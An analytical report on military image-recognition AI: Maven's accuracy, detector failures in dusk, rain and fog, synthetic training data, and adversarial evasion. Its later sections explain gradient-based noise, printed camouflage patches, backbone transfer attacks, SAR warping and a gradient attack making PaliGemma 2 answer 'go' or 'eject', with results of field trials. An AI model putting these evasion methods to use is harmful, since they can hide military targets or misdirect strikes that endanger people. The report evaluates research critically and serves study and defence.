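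Military Times doesn't report which objects the Pentagon counted, how many images it used, or whether the analysts had the same images and as much time as they wanted. It also doesn't define "correctly identify". The 60% could be recall, meaning Maven missed 40 of every 100 objects, or precision, meaning 40 of every 100 boxes were wrong, and these problems have different remedies. The comparison suggests that trained people were clearly better than the software at the time, but if they are much slower, they may still be the worse choice for searching thousands of images.

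Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. The article presents the Pentagon data as confirmation, but Maven's worst figure was for weather and visibility. Fog and camouflage may both halve a recogniser's performance, but a figure for one is not evidence about the other.

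The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer accuracy figure for Maven. The software has had more than two years to improve since Bloomberg's report, so 60% is best read as a historical figure. Ukraine's 70% claim is more recent, but without a test method it can't show whether the technology has improved.

### Newer models at dusk, in rain and at a distance

Published tests of recent detectors suggest that some conditions, but not all, have become manageable. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a study by two high-school researchers, tested three detectors of different designs on search-and-rescue drone photographs of people in open country. It added simulated rain, smoke, dust, darkness and other disturbances at three strengths. It fixed each detector's confidence threshold in advance on clear images, as a user in the field would have to.

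In rain, the detectors lost at most 11% of their recall on one of the two image collections. In the darkest simulated setting, they found nobody in either collection. That setting left about 4.5% of the original light, which the researchers compare to a dim dusk. In 300 real night images from drones, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. Retraining on milder darkness raised recall by 6 to 19 points in the darkest simulated setting, but the gain didn't carry over to the real night images.

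The conditions that cause trouble are also hard to predict. The strongest smoke and dust settings reduced image contrast almost equally, but the YOLOv11 detector had a recall of 39% in the smoke and 6% in the dust. When a detector did find someone, it usually put the box in the right place. Most failures were therefore frames with no box, which look the same to an operator as frames with nobody in them.

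These results are for small human figures in ordinary colour images. An army has larger objects to find and would use thermal cameras at night. But thermal images differ from the colour photographs on which such a detector was first trained, so using them also introduces a shift. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) warn in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, that vision-language models have learned mainly from colour images and may be poorly suited to thermal ones.

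Vision-language models are large networks trained on pictures and text together, and can name objects they weren't specifically trained to recognise. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory, used a detector only to draw boxes around anything that looked like a vehicle, then used a vision-language model to name what was in each box. On a military image collection with eight vehicle classes, GPT-4o chose the right name 73.6% of the time at one kilometre, about the same at two, and 36.4% at three to five. CLIP, a much smaller model from 2021, was right 18.4% of the time at one kilometre.

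The large models clearly recognise military vehicles better than CLIP does, but the study's exact figures need to be replicated. When the models could name vehicles freely, adding rain to simulated desert images lowered the scores of all 13 by between 2.96 and 3.03 percentage points. All 13 also scored about six points lower on a collection of road scenes than on the desert images. Separate measurements on only 200 desert images would normally vary much more from model to model. The newest models tested date from 2024, and later ones may do better. Ranasinghe and colleagues consider such models too slow for real-time use and suggest using them to train smaller ones.

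In one example that resembles the MSTAR problem, GPT-4o called a tank in heavy simulated rain a boat, and its explanation mentioned a curved hull and the surrounding water. A larger model can describe the background and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Can synthetic images fill the gaps?

Rendering or generating pictures of a tank at dusk is far easier than photographing a hostile one. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such pictures help a detector tell 15 military vehicles apart, among them the Leopard, the Abrams and the T-90. The training data contained either 8 or 24 real photographs of each vehicle, to which the researchers added 150 images per vehicle, either rendered from 3D models or generated by FLUX, an image generator fine-tuned on the same photographs.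 In one version, outlines taken from the 3D models guided the generator so that the vehicle appeared from the intended angle. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) on real photographs, under the usual overlap rule.

| Training images | 8 real per vehicle | 24 real per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9% | 83.1% |
| Real and generated | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Real and simulated | 77.8% | 87.9% |
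| Real, simulated and outline-guided | 82.7% | 89.3% |

Simulated images alone gave a score of only 26.6%. With eight real photographs per vehicle, adding 4,500 synthetic images raised the score by about 20 points, to roughly the level reached by adding 240 real photographs instead. The synthetic images are therefore much more useful to an army that can't get those extra photographs than to one that can.

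The experiment is weaker evidence for filling gaps with synthetic images than the scores suggest. The test photographs came from the same web collection as the training ones and mostly showed vehicles close up. Without outlines, the generator tended to produce frontal, close-range views regardless of the text prompt, and these happened to resemble the test photographs. The researchers also used 150 further real photographs to choose the best version of each detector. They didn't test whether synthetic dusk, snow or steep angles prepare a detector for real ones, and there is reason for doubt because AegisBench's simulated darkness didn't help on real night images. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) describes a better way to test this, in which researchers re-render the same scenes in different seasons and weather with the same cameras and flight paths.

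A generator also depends on the pictures it was trained on. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a comparison in which classifiers trained on real pictures selected from the training data of the generator Stable Diffusion consistently did better than classifiers trained on its generated images. If no photograph of a new vehicle exists, generated images of it can only be guesswork, while engineers can at least build a 3D model using what they know from other intelligence.

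Larger pretrained models make it possible to train a useful detector on very few examples, as the 62.9% from eight photographs per vehicle shows. But Hofmeijer and colleagues note that even large foundation models do worse on unfamiliar data, especially in specialised fields such as the military. Adding data helps most when it covers conditions missing from the existing training set.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

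Suppose a drone flies over ten vehicles and its recogniser misses at least nine of them. Maven's figures, treated as the share of vehicles found, give an idea of how suspicious this should look. If the recogniser normally finds 60%, and each vehicle is a separate chance, the probability of such a result is

$$10(0.6)(0.4)^9+(0.4)^{10}\approx 0.2\%$$

If it finds 30%, as it might in bad weather, the probability is

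$$10(0.3)(0.7)^9+(0.7)^{10}\approx 15\%$$

Such a run of failures would happen by chance on about one flight in 600 in clear weather, so an army that saw one would have good reason to look for an adversarial patch, a backdoor or a broken camera. In fog it would happen on one flight in seven. Both figures are too low, because vehicles parked in the same treeline tend to be missed together.

The same problem affects anyone who claims that an attack worked. If soldiers attach a printed pattern to a truck and a drone overlooks it at dusk, the dusk alone may have caused the miss. To check, they would need to fly the same drone over the same truck in the same light without the pattern. TNO's poisoned detectors often made the intended error even without the patch. Evidence from inside a model is also ambiguous. Scharf and colleagues made a model rely on tampered backgrounds, but models trained on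 MSTAR often learn to rely on untouched ones, so a detector's reliance on the background doesn't prove sabotage.

An army therefore needs to measure failure rates for each combination of sensor, angle, season and weather before anyone suspects an attack. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to find the vehicles the recogniser missed, either with another sensor or by searching the images by hand. If the army stores only the boxes the detector drew, it will have no record of those vehicles.

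## How can a trained recogniser be deceived?

In an evasion attack, an enemy deliberately looks for ways to make a detector fail, calculating which change to an image or a scene would do the most damage. Fog and snow also make detectors fail, but by accident. An evasion attack can succeed even against a detector that was trained on clean data and has performed well in all weathers.

### Small changes that add up

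Let $x$ be an image, $y$ the correct answer and $F$ the trained detector. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the detector's answer is from the correct one. The attacker wants a change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible without altering any pixel by more than a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every pixel } i$$

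This is training in reverse. Developers hold the images fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the loss, whereas the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a one-step attack that uses only the gradient's sign:

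$$\delta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big)$$

Every pixel becomes brighter or darker by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever raises the loss.

A linear model shows why such a crude step can work. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "tank". The image has $n=100{,}000$ pixels, about as many as TNO's 320 by 320 images, and the weights have an average size of $m=0.01$. The attacker may change each pixel by $\epsilon=0.01$, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one:

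$$\Delta s=\epsilon\, m\, n=0.01\times 0.01\times 100{,}000=10$$

Each pixel's change lowers the score for "tank" by only 0.0001, but together the 100,000 changes lower it by 10. If the software converts scores to confidence with the usual logistic function, a fall from +5 to −5 reduces the confidence for "tank" from 99.3% to 0.7%.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because about half the changes raise it and half lower it. If all the weights have a size of about 0.01, the typical net change is $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}\approx 0.03$, about 1/300 of the attacker's. A detector that works well on grainy images can therefore still be easy to attack.

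Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. With a step of 0.25, they made a simple classifier misread 99.9% of test images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its wrong answers. That is a large change, though people can still read the digits. On a photograph, an invisible step of 0.007 changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

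The linear explanation leaves a lot out. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they act like one weighted sum for a small range of similar images and like a different one beyond it. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from an image to its attacked version through small image classifiers. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas the linear explanation implies it should stay within one. The slope along the way differed from the slope at the starting image by more than 250% on average. The sum above therefore shows how tiny changes can add up, but it can't predict how far a real detector's score will move. Attackers deal with the changing slope by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient after each one.

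### Noise in the camera feed

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) describes a test of this kind of attack on a military vehicle detector at TNO. The researchers trained a YOLOv3 detector on thermal daytime video from a public collection that shows nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and an SUV, at distances of one to 4.5 kilometres. They then computed one noise pattern to add to every frame. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness steps, which they judged hard to notice.

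The pattern was computed only from vehicles at 1,500 metres. At the other distances, it cut the detector's mAP from 55% to 7% on average. Random noise of the same strength left mAP at 55%, and the same pattern with its pixels shuffled left it at 46%, so the arrangement of the changes caused most of the drop, as in the linear example. The paper's abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% across distances, but the median of its results by distance is about 90%. The reduction at 4,500 metres was 100%, which means little because the detector scored only 10% there without any attack.

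There seem to be few occasions for such an attack in war. The attacker needs the detector's weights to compute the pattern, and control of the images between the camera and the detector to add it. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that an insider, a cyber theft or captured hardware could supply the weights, and that a corrupted software update or physical access during maintenance could provide the control. They consider success unlikely, given the layers of security around military systems. An enemy with that much access could also freeze the picture, although an operator would be more likely to notice. The crew of a tank under a drone has no access to the drone's image data, so it can only change what is in front of the camera.

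### How a patch replaces the noise

An adversarial patch can change pixels by large amounts, to any printable colour, but only within a limited area. The pattern has to work from angles and distances that nobody knows in advance, whereas noise computed for one exact image usually stops working when the camera moves slightly.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by optimising over many views at once. Let $p$ be the pattern and $t$ one set of viewing conditions, such as a rotation, a distance and a level of light, drawn from a range $T$. The attacker looks for the pattern with the best average result:

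$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(p)\big)\big]$$

A program renders the pattern under a few dozen randomly chosen conditions, computes the average gradient, adjusts the pattern slightly and repeats with new conditions. The full method also penalises visible differences from the original object.

Athalye and colleagues coloured a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, gave another wrong label in 16 and identified the turtle correctly in two. A baseball coloured to pass for an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10. They also found that deceiving a classifier under a wider range of conditions generally requires a stronger change to the object's appearance. This matters for military use because a vehicle may have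 to hide from a satellite directly overhead in the morning and from a low-flying drone at dusk.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, applied the idea to aircraft seen from above. Their program pasted a patch onto every plane in a batch of aerial images, with random rotation, noise and contrast, and ran the images through a YOLOv2 detector. It then changed the patch to reduce

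$$L=\alpha L_{\text{nps}}+\beta L_{\text{tv}}+L_{\text{obj}}$$

$L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest score in the image for the presence of any object, so lowering it hides the planes. $L_{\text{nps}}$ penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and $L_{\text{tv}}$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which would otherwise turn the patch into fine noise. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much these two terms count. Because a plane can point in any direction, the finished patches consisted mostly of circular patterns. One patch took about 30 hours on a single graphics card, so computing power is no obstacle.

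The researchers compared each patch with a patch of random noise of the same size, because covering part of a plane with any pattern makes the plane harder to detect. The scores are average precision, the one-class version of mAP.

| Patch | Share of the plane's box | With random noise | With computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the plane | 4% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the plane | 1% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
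| Large, beside the plane | 4% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch hid planes best, but noise of the same size achieved about half that effect. The small patch is the more striking result, because noise of its size had little effect. Splitting the small patch in two brought no benefit, and a less colourful version was much weaker, which makes it harder to design a pattern that people also won't notice. That may not matter if software passes on only the frames in which it has detected something, because analysts would then never see a conspicuous patch in a frame with no detections.

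The researchers ran all of these tests on a computer, pasting patches into existing images, and had full access to the detector. They also counted as real only the planes that the detector had found in the unpatched images, so its score without a patch was 100% by definition.

Painting the whole vehicle gives an attacker more room, but the results depend on how the images are made. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Vehicle Detection in Synthetic Overhead Imagery*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, computed patterns for simulated cars seen from above. An unrestricted pattern hid 95.77% of the cars in images from the rendering program used to compute it. In a second, more realistic renderer with different backgrounds, it hid 70.02%. (Both figures subtract any cars that the new paint made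 easier to find.)

Even the 70% overstates the method's effect, because any odd paint job would have achieved part of it. Random patterns hid 16.31% of the cars in the second renderer, though only 0.88% in the first. Another pattern, which a crew could apply with stickers, used 15-centimetre squares in five preset colours and left the windows clear. It hid only 12.7% of the cars in the first renderer and, oddly, 44.64% in the second, where random squares in preset colours hid 20.24% even though they also covered the windows. In the first renderer, the limited colours and clear windows caused the loss, because the same design without the squares did no better (12.58%). In the second, the design hid only 26.43% without the squares, and it is unclear why they helped.

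### Hiding, mislabelling and creating objects

The same optimisation can serve three aims, depending on which part of the detector's output the attacker tries to change. To hide a tank, the attacker must lower the confidence of every box the detector might draw around it. Getting below the usual threshold may not be enough, because the operator can lower it. In one of Adhikari and colleagues' examples, the detector's confidence in jets with a noise patch was mostly between 0.45 and 0.78. With the computed patch, it fell to between 0.01 and 0.04, apart from one jet at 0.14. A threshold low enough to detect those jets would probably fill the screen with false alarms.

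To mislabel an object, the attacker leaves the box in place and raises the score of a different class. The turtle was an example, and Adhikari and colleagues cite a naval one, in which Aurdal and colleagues made patches that caused a classifier to label military vessels as civilian. A false label can be more useful to the attacker than no box, because a truck on a road looks normal. Van Lier and colleagues point out that when an attack removes every box, an analyst may wonder why a busy road suddenly contains no vehicles.

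An attacker can create a false detection by raising the recogniser's confidence in a box where nothing of interest stands. This can cause the force using the recogniser to waste weapons and attention, and can get people killed if the spot is next to a house.

### When the attacker doesn't have the model

An attacker without access to the enemy's detector can compute a patch on a substitute and hope that it transfers to the real one. It often does, because developers train their models on similar images to do similar jobs, so the models rely on many of the same visual features. In the linear example, two models with similar weights would have nearly the same worst-case change. Goodfellow and colleagues saw it as a strength of their explanation that it accounted for images that mislead several differently built models.

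An attack usually succeeds less often against a model it was not computed on, but the size of the drop depends on the models and the images. In a test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a network that reads handwritten digits misread 89.4% of the images when the attack was computed on that kind of network, but only 40.9% when it was computed on a second network trained to resist such attacks. For patches, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer in both directions between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN, which has a different design. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports an average success rate of over 54% on detectors that its patches were not computed for.

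The studies use different images, attacks and definitions of success, so their results are hard to compare. Some of the apparent transfer may also come from the patch covering part of the object. In the TNO experiment, the large noise patch cut average precision to 52.3% without any computed pattern, so a patch that failed to transfer could still look partly successful. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) controls for this by comparing the patch's effect on each model with that of a plain object of the same size. Transfer figures without such a comparison are best read as upper limits.

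An attacker can improve the odds of fooling an unknown detector by optimising one pattern against several detectors at once. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did this with three detectors, but they tested the result on the same three, so their figures don't measure transfer to an unknown one. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, whose own experiments are described below, cite earlier work by Katzir and Elovici which found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular attack would transfer to an unseen model. An average over 1,000 images therefore doesn't show whether a tank crew's one patch will work, and the crew may not get a second try.

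The attacker's position is much better if the army built its detector on a public pretrained model. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied the backbone, the pretrained part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its features. Developers add a few layers on top and fine-tune the result for their own task. The researchers' simplest attack ignores the task and only tries to make the backbone's description of the altered image as different as possible from its description of the original:

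$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\ 1-\cos\big(B(x+\delta),\,B(x)\big)$$

$B$ is the backbone, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the backbone's description is badly wrong, the layers on top have little useful information for classification, whatever classes they were trained on.

Across 352 fine-tuned classifiers and about 20,000 pairings of attack and target, this attack was nearly as strong as a white-box attack and outperformed a strong black-box method that learns by querying the target. Such methods typically need 1,000 to 100,000 queries, which no enemy could send to a drone. Knowing the backbone's weights helped the attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developers had made the model.

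Other researchers now treat this as a standard threat. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) assumes an attacker who downloads a public backbone, knows nothing about the final task and wants the finished model to give a particular wrong answer. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) looks for a defence against a similar attacker who will accept any wrong answer. In both papers, the attack is meant to keep working after fine-tuning.

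It may not work as well on a military detector. Arakelyan and colleagues attacked classifiers with pixel-level noise, not detectors with printed patches. Van Lier and colleagues also found that noise computed for one detector was less effective against others used with different kinds of images. They trained separate detectors for thermal daytime, thermal night-time and visible-light video, all from the same public weights. Noise computed for thermal daytime video cut mAP by up to 97% on average under its own conditions, but by only 39% on night-time video and 29% in visible light. Noise computed for visible light cut mAP by 7% and 2% on the two thermal sets. Because the images changed along with the detectors, the experiment can't show which change weakened the attack. The results suggest, however, that an enemy who downloads the right pretrained model still needs images from the right kind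 of sensor.

### Radar images

A printed patch is useless against SAR because colour doesn't affect how a surface reflects radar pulses. Digital attacks on radar images are also harder to conceal. Most of a SAR image is dim, fairly uniform ground, and the vehicle appears as a small group of bright points. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SRAW-Attack* that because the image contains so little information, an attack has to make larger changes to succeed, which people can see.

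One attack bends the image instead of adding noise to it. It places a grid of nine points over the image, one on the vehicle and eight on the ground around it. It uses the gradient to calculate where to move each point, then stretches the image smoothly to fit. The attack lets the central point move only slightly, which keeps the vehicle's shape, but lets the outer points move further. This exploits the fact that models trained on MSTAR tend to identify vehicles partly by the ground around them.

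Without an attack, the eight networks tested identified 96–99.7% of MSTAR vehicles correctly. The bending attack succeeded against 78.62% of the images they had got right, compared with 74.11% for the best of eight other attacks. Its success rate ranged from 70.59% to 85.94% across the networks. Compressing the images as JPEG files, which can destroy fine noise, barely helped. Against one network, it reduced the success rate from 81.73% to 78.60%.

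The claim that the changes are hard to see is less convincing. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means two images are identical, the bent images scored 0.57, the best of the nine attacks but only just ahead of the runner-up at 0.56. They had a clearer advantage on a different measure, designed to match human judgement.

These figures also come from white-box attacks, computed on the same network they were tested on, so they don't show what an enemy without access to the model could do. The networks classify vehicles but don't locate them, so the attack could produce a wrong label but could not hide a vehicle from a detector.

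An army cannot warp the ground itself, so to carry out this kind of attack physically it would have to change the echoes that reach the radar, either by altering the vehicle's reflecting surfaces or by transmitting false signals. Zhang and colleagues say their method would be challenging to use in practice and suggest deceptive jamming, which feeds false echoes to the radar, as one possible route. Parking on ground unlike any in the enemy's training data may be an easier way to exploit the same weakness. Shaya's network did far worse in unfamiliar scenes, so a crew might gain more from this than from any computed pattern.

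### Do vision-language models resist?

Vision-language models can recognise objects they weren't specifically trained to find, but the limited evidence available gives no reason to think they are immune to deception. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that takes an image and a question. The image showed a red traffic light and the question was "should I stop or go?" The attackers, who had the whole model and knew the question, used the gradient to change the pixels so that "go" became more likely than "stop". The model's internal score for "stop" fell from 13.1 at the fourth step to 5.6 after 20 steps, while its score for "go" rose from 11.8 to 13.7.

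This is an old attack applied to a new kind of model, and one image can't show how often it would succeed. The model is also small and has public weights. An attacker can't compute gradients for a model that runs only on its owner's servers, and would have to build the attack on another model and rely on it to transfer. But many vision-language models contain a separately published image encoder, in this case SigLIP, so an attack on the encoder might also work on other models that share it. Arakelyan and colleagues tested only classifiers, so this remains an open question.

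NVIDIA also tried a patch attack, in which the attacker could alter only a white square in the image. The patch worked on the computer, but it was so sensitive to position, light and camera noise that the company considers it unlikely to work as a real sticker. Averaging over viewing conditions, as Athalye and colleagues did, should make such patches less sensitive, but NVIDIA gives no results for that.

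Vision-language models add new weaknesses. A conventional detector can only choose from its list of classes, so at worst it picks the wrong one. NVIDIA used the same method to make PaliGemma 2 answer "eject", a word that the designers of a traffic system would have had no reason to expect. The developers of any program that acts on the model's answers have to decide in advance how it should handle nonsensical ones.

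These models can also read, so writing in the scene may influence their answers. A crew would need only paint to label an army truck "ambulance", although falsely using protected medical markings can break the law of war. It is unclear how well painted words would work against overhead surveillance. At the resolution Yeghiazaryan and colleagues used, a letter one metre tall would be eight pixels high and barely legible, but a drone flying low would capture it in much more detail.

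A recogniser may also combine a detector, which draws the boxes, with a vision-language model, as the one Ranasinghe and colleagues tested did. A patch that hides a tank from the detector would then defeat the whole system, because the vision-language model would never receive that part of the image.

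## Do laboratory attacks work in the field?

Most of the attacks described so far have been tested only on a computer. In the field, a tank crew would have to print the pattern and fix it to the vehicle, and the pattern may no longer work once distance, dust, sunlight and a moving camera change how it looks. Few researchers have tested printed patterns from above. *CBA* (2023), a paper on patterns placed in the background of aerial scenes, called physical attacks on aerial detection "somewhat scarce", and the published trials are still small.

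### Two trials that disagreed

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, concluded that such attacks are "a realistic threat". They attacked a YOLOv3 detector they had fine-tuned on overhead pictures of cars. They photographed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They computed patterns that lowered the detector's objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long, laid on the ground so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the car.

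They used one measure on the computer and another outdoors. If a car has the score $s$ without the pattern and $\tilde s$ with it, then

$$\text{AORR}=\text{average over all cars of }\frac{s-\tilde s}{s},\qquad \text{OSR}=\frac{\text{average }\tilde s\text{ over frames with the pattern}}{\text{average }s\text{ over frames without it}}$$

The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) requires the same image with and without the pattern, which is easy to arrange on a computer. Outdoors, the light and camera position change between shots, so the objectness score ratio (OSR) compares averages over two videos instead. A successful attack has a high AORR or a low OSR.

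In tests on a computer, the roof sheet reduced objectness by 71% in the side street and 88% in the car park, compared with 29% and 51% for random patterns of the same size. The strips reduced it by 81% in the side street, compared with 22% for random patterns. With printed roof sheets, the ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 in the side street, and 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 for the three cars in the car park.

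A lower score doesn't always hide the car. If a car starts at 0.9, a ratio of 0.29 lowers its score to about 0.26, below the usual threshold of 0.5, but a ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to about 0.67, so the car stays on the operator's screen. Du and colleagues didn't print any random patterns, so it is unclear how much of the outdoor effect came just from covering the roof with paper. In the least successful case the score fell by 25%, about half the drop that a random pattern caused in the computer tests on car park images.

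*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) came to the opposite conclusion. The team, mostly from RAND, drove a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert with a printed square pattern 1.2 metres wide on its roof, and laid other patterns on the ground along its route. A drone filmed it, mostly from about 120 metres. They ran the footage through four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector and found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended.

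The same patterns had greatly reduced mAP in computer tests. The larger one cut the mAP of a detector trained on images of cars taken from aircraft from 45% to zero, while a random pattern of the same size cut it to 27%. For a detector trained on drone photographs of a Humvee, mAP fell from 71% to 2%, but average recall, which counts even low-confidence boxes, fell only from 77% to 73%. The pattern seems mainly to have made the Humvee detector add false boxes while still detecting the real vehicle.

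### Why the results differed

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN, four versions |
| Height | 40 and 60 m | Mostly about 120 m |
| Outdoor images | 7,351 video frames of three cars | 22 videos of one Jeep |
| Images used to compute the patterns | 1,280 photographs of the same two places | Existing satellite, aircraft and drone collections |
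| Aim of the computation | Lower the highest objectness score | Increase the detector's total error |
| Result on the computer | Objectness down 71–88% | mAP down from 45% to 0% and from 71% to 2% |
| Result with printed patterns | Objectness down 25–80% | No visible effect |

Scale probably explains most of the disagreement. Hartnett and colleagues computed some of their patterns on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. At that scale, a pattern 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres wide on the ground, but they printed it at 1.2 metres, 40 times smaller. The drone's height and camera then changed the scale again. In one digital test, shrinking the pattern to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Du and colleagues instead sized each pattern to match its real dimensions in the scene, and slightly varied its rotation, brightness and contrast while computing it.

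Other checks by Hartnett and colleagues support the same conclusion. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced false detections, so printing alone hadn't ruined the patterns. Patterns pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so the scenery wasn't the problem either. The team computed one pattern with random resizing between half and double its size, which didn't help, but that range is far short of a factor of 40.

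The two teams also looked for different effects. Du and colleagues would record a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 as a 26% reduction. Hartnett and colleagues mostly checked whether boxes appeared or vanished, so they might have missed a fall of that size. Their patterns were also a poor way to hide the Jeep, because an operator who sees false boxes on a vehicle's roof still knows that something is there, as the team acknowledged. They put the patterns on the roof so they could film them against many backgrounds.

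The desert detectors were weak. The version trained on satellite images had an mAP of 5% on its own test set, and in the desert it called the Jeep a haul truck or, from close up, a building. Hartnett and colleagues defend using such detectors by arguing that many real users will also lightly fine-tune a pretrained model and use it in unfamiliar conditions. That may be true, but a detector that mistakes a Jeep for a building is failing even without an attack.

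The results are therefore compatible. An attacker who has the detector, photographs of the place and a good idea of the camera's height can lower the detector's confidence with a sheet of paper. A pattern made without that preparation may have no effect. Both teams drew broader conclusions than their trials supported. Hartnett and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with current models and methods, but they tried only one attack and mostly left out the averaging over viewing conditions that helps patterns work outdoors. Du and colleagues described a threat to satellite imagery, but they filmed from no higher than 60 metres. At 30 centimetres per pixel, their roof sheet would be about four pixels by three, which leaves very little room for a pattern.

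### The best pattern depends on the measure

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports new computer results but no new field trial. Its table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues, and all 11 ratios and both frame totals are identical to those from the earlier trial. The computer results come from the side street images and a YOLOv3 detector, which had an mAP of 56.2% without any pattern. The last column shows the outdoor ratios for two parked cars in sunlight, the only conditions in which Du and colleagues tried both designs.

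| Pattern | AORR, computed (random) | mAP, computed (random) | Outdoor OSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet on the roof | 72.6% (29.1%) | 6.0% (20.0%) | 0.25 and 0.29 |
| Three strips around the car | 85.5% (20.7%) | 7.5% (27.3%) | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Two strips beside the car | 67.4% (15.7%) | 10.9% (39.7%) | – |

The three strips had the highest AORR, 85.51%, but the roof sheet worked better outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground depend on their exact position relative to the car, so small placement errors and changes of viewpoint weaken them, whereas a roof sheet moves with the car. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it, and the outdoor comparison used only two cars.

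The choice of measure may also explain part of the reversal, because the roof sheet was already slightly better on the computer when judged by mAP. The choice also affects another of Woo and Lee's conclusions, that adding simulated rain, fog and snow while computing a pattern makes it weaker. For the roof sheet, AORR fell from 72.6% to 53.8%, which fits that conclusion, but mAP also fell, from 6.0% to 4.1%, which means a stronger attack. Judged by mAP, the attack was stronger with simulated weather in all six comparisons. An attacker would care most about how often the vehicle still appears on the operator's screen, and neither measure gives that directly. Du and colleagues came closer when they also plotted the share of frames in which each car stayed above a given threshold.

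Woo and Lee found that the strips reduced objectness by 33% with no penalty on abrupt colour changes and by 81% with a moderate one. With a very heavy penalty, the reduction fell to 47% because the pattern had become almost a single colour. Fine detail probably contributes little because most of it disappears when the pattern shrinks to its real size in an aerial image.

### What printers and altitude allow

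Most researchers designing adversarial patterns assume a generic set of printable colours. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* instead measured one printer's output by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The printed colours were on average 46% less vivid than those requested. The study then computed patterns from either the measured colours or an idealised set, and tested them on 2,534 rendered views of three vehicles from heights of 19 to 63 metres.

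The duller colours made the attack stronger against three of six segmentation networks, which mark the vehicle pixel by pixel instead of drawing a box, and weaker against two of four detectors. The researchers tried further palettes and found that the particular hues mattered more than the number of colours or their vividness, neither of which explained the difference. It is still unclear why.

Against detectors, though, neither set of colours had much effect. The patterns made the four detectors miss 3–7% of the vehicles they had previously found, but an ordinary decal of the same size made them miss 1–5%. The largest effect beyond that of the decal was 2.6 percentage points. One of the four detectors was RetinaNet, whose weights the researchers had used to compute the patterns, so full knowledge of a detector did not guarantee success. Requiring a printed design to look like ordinary cargo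 markings limited it further. In a matched test on one segmentation network, the full set of realism constraints cut the success rate from 4.2% to 0.1%.

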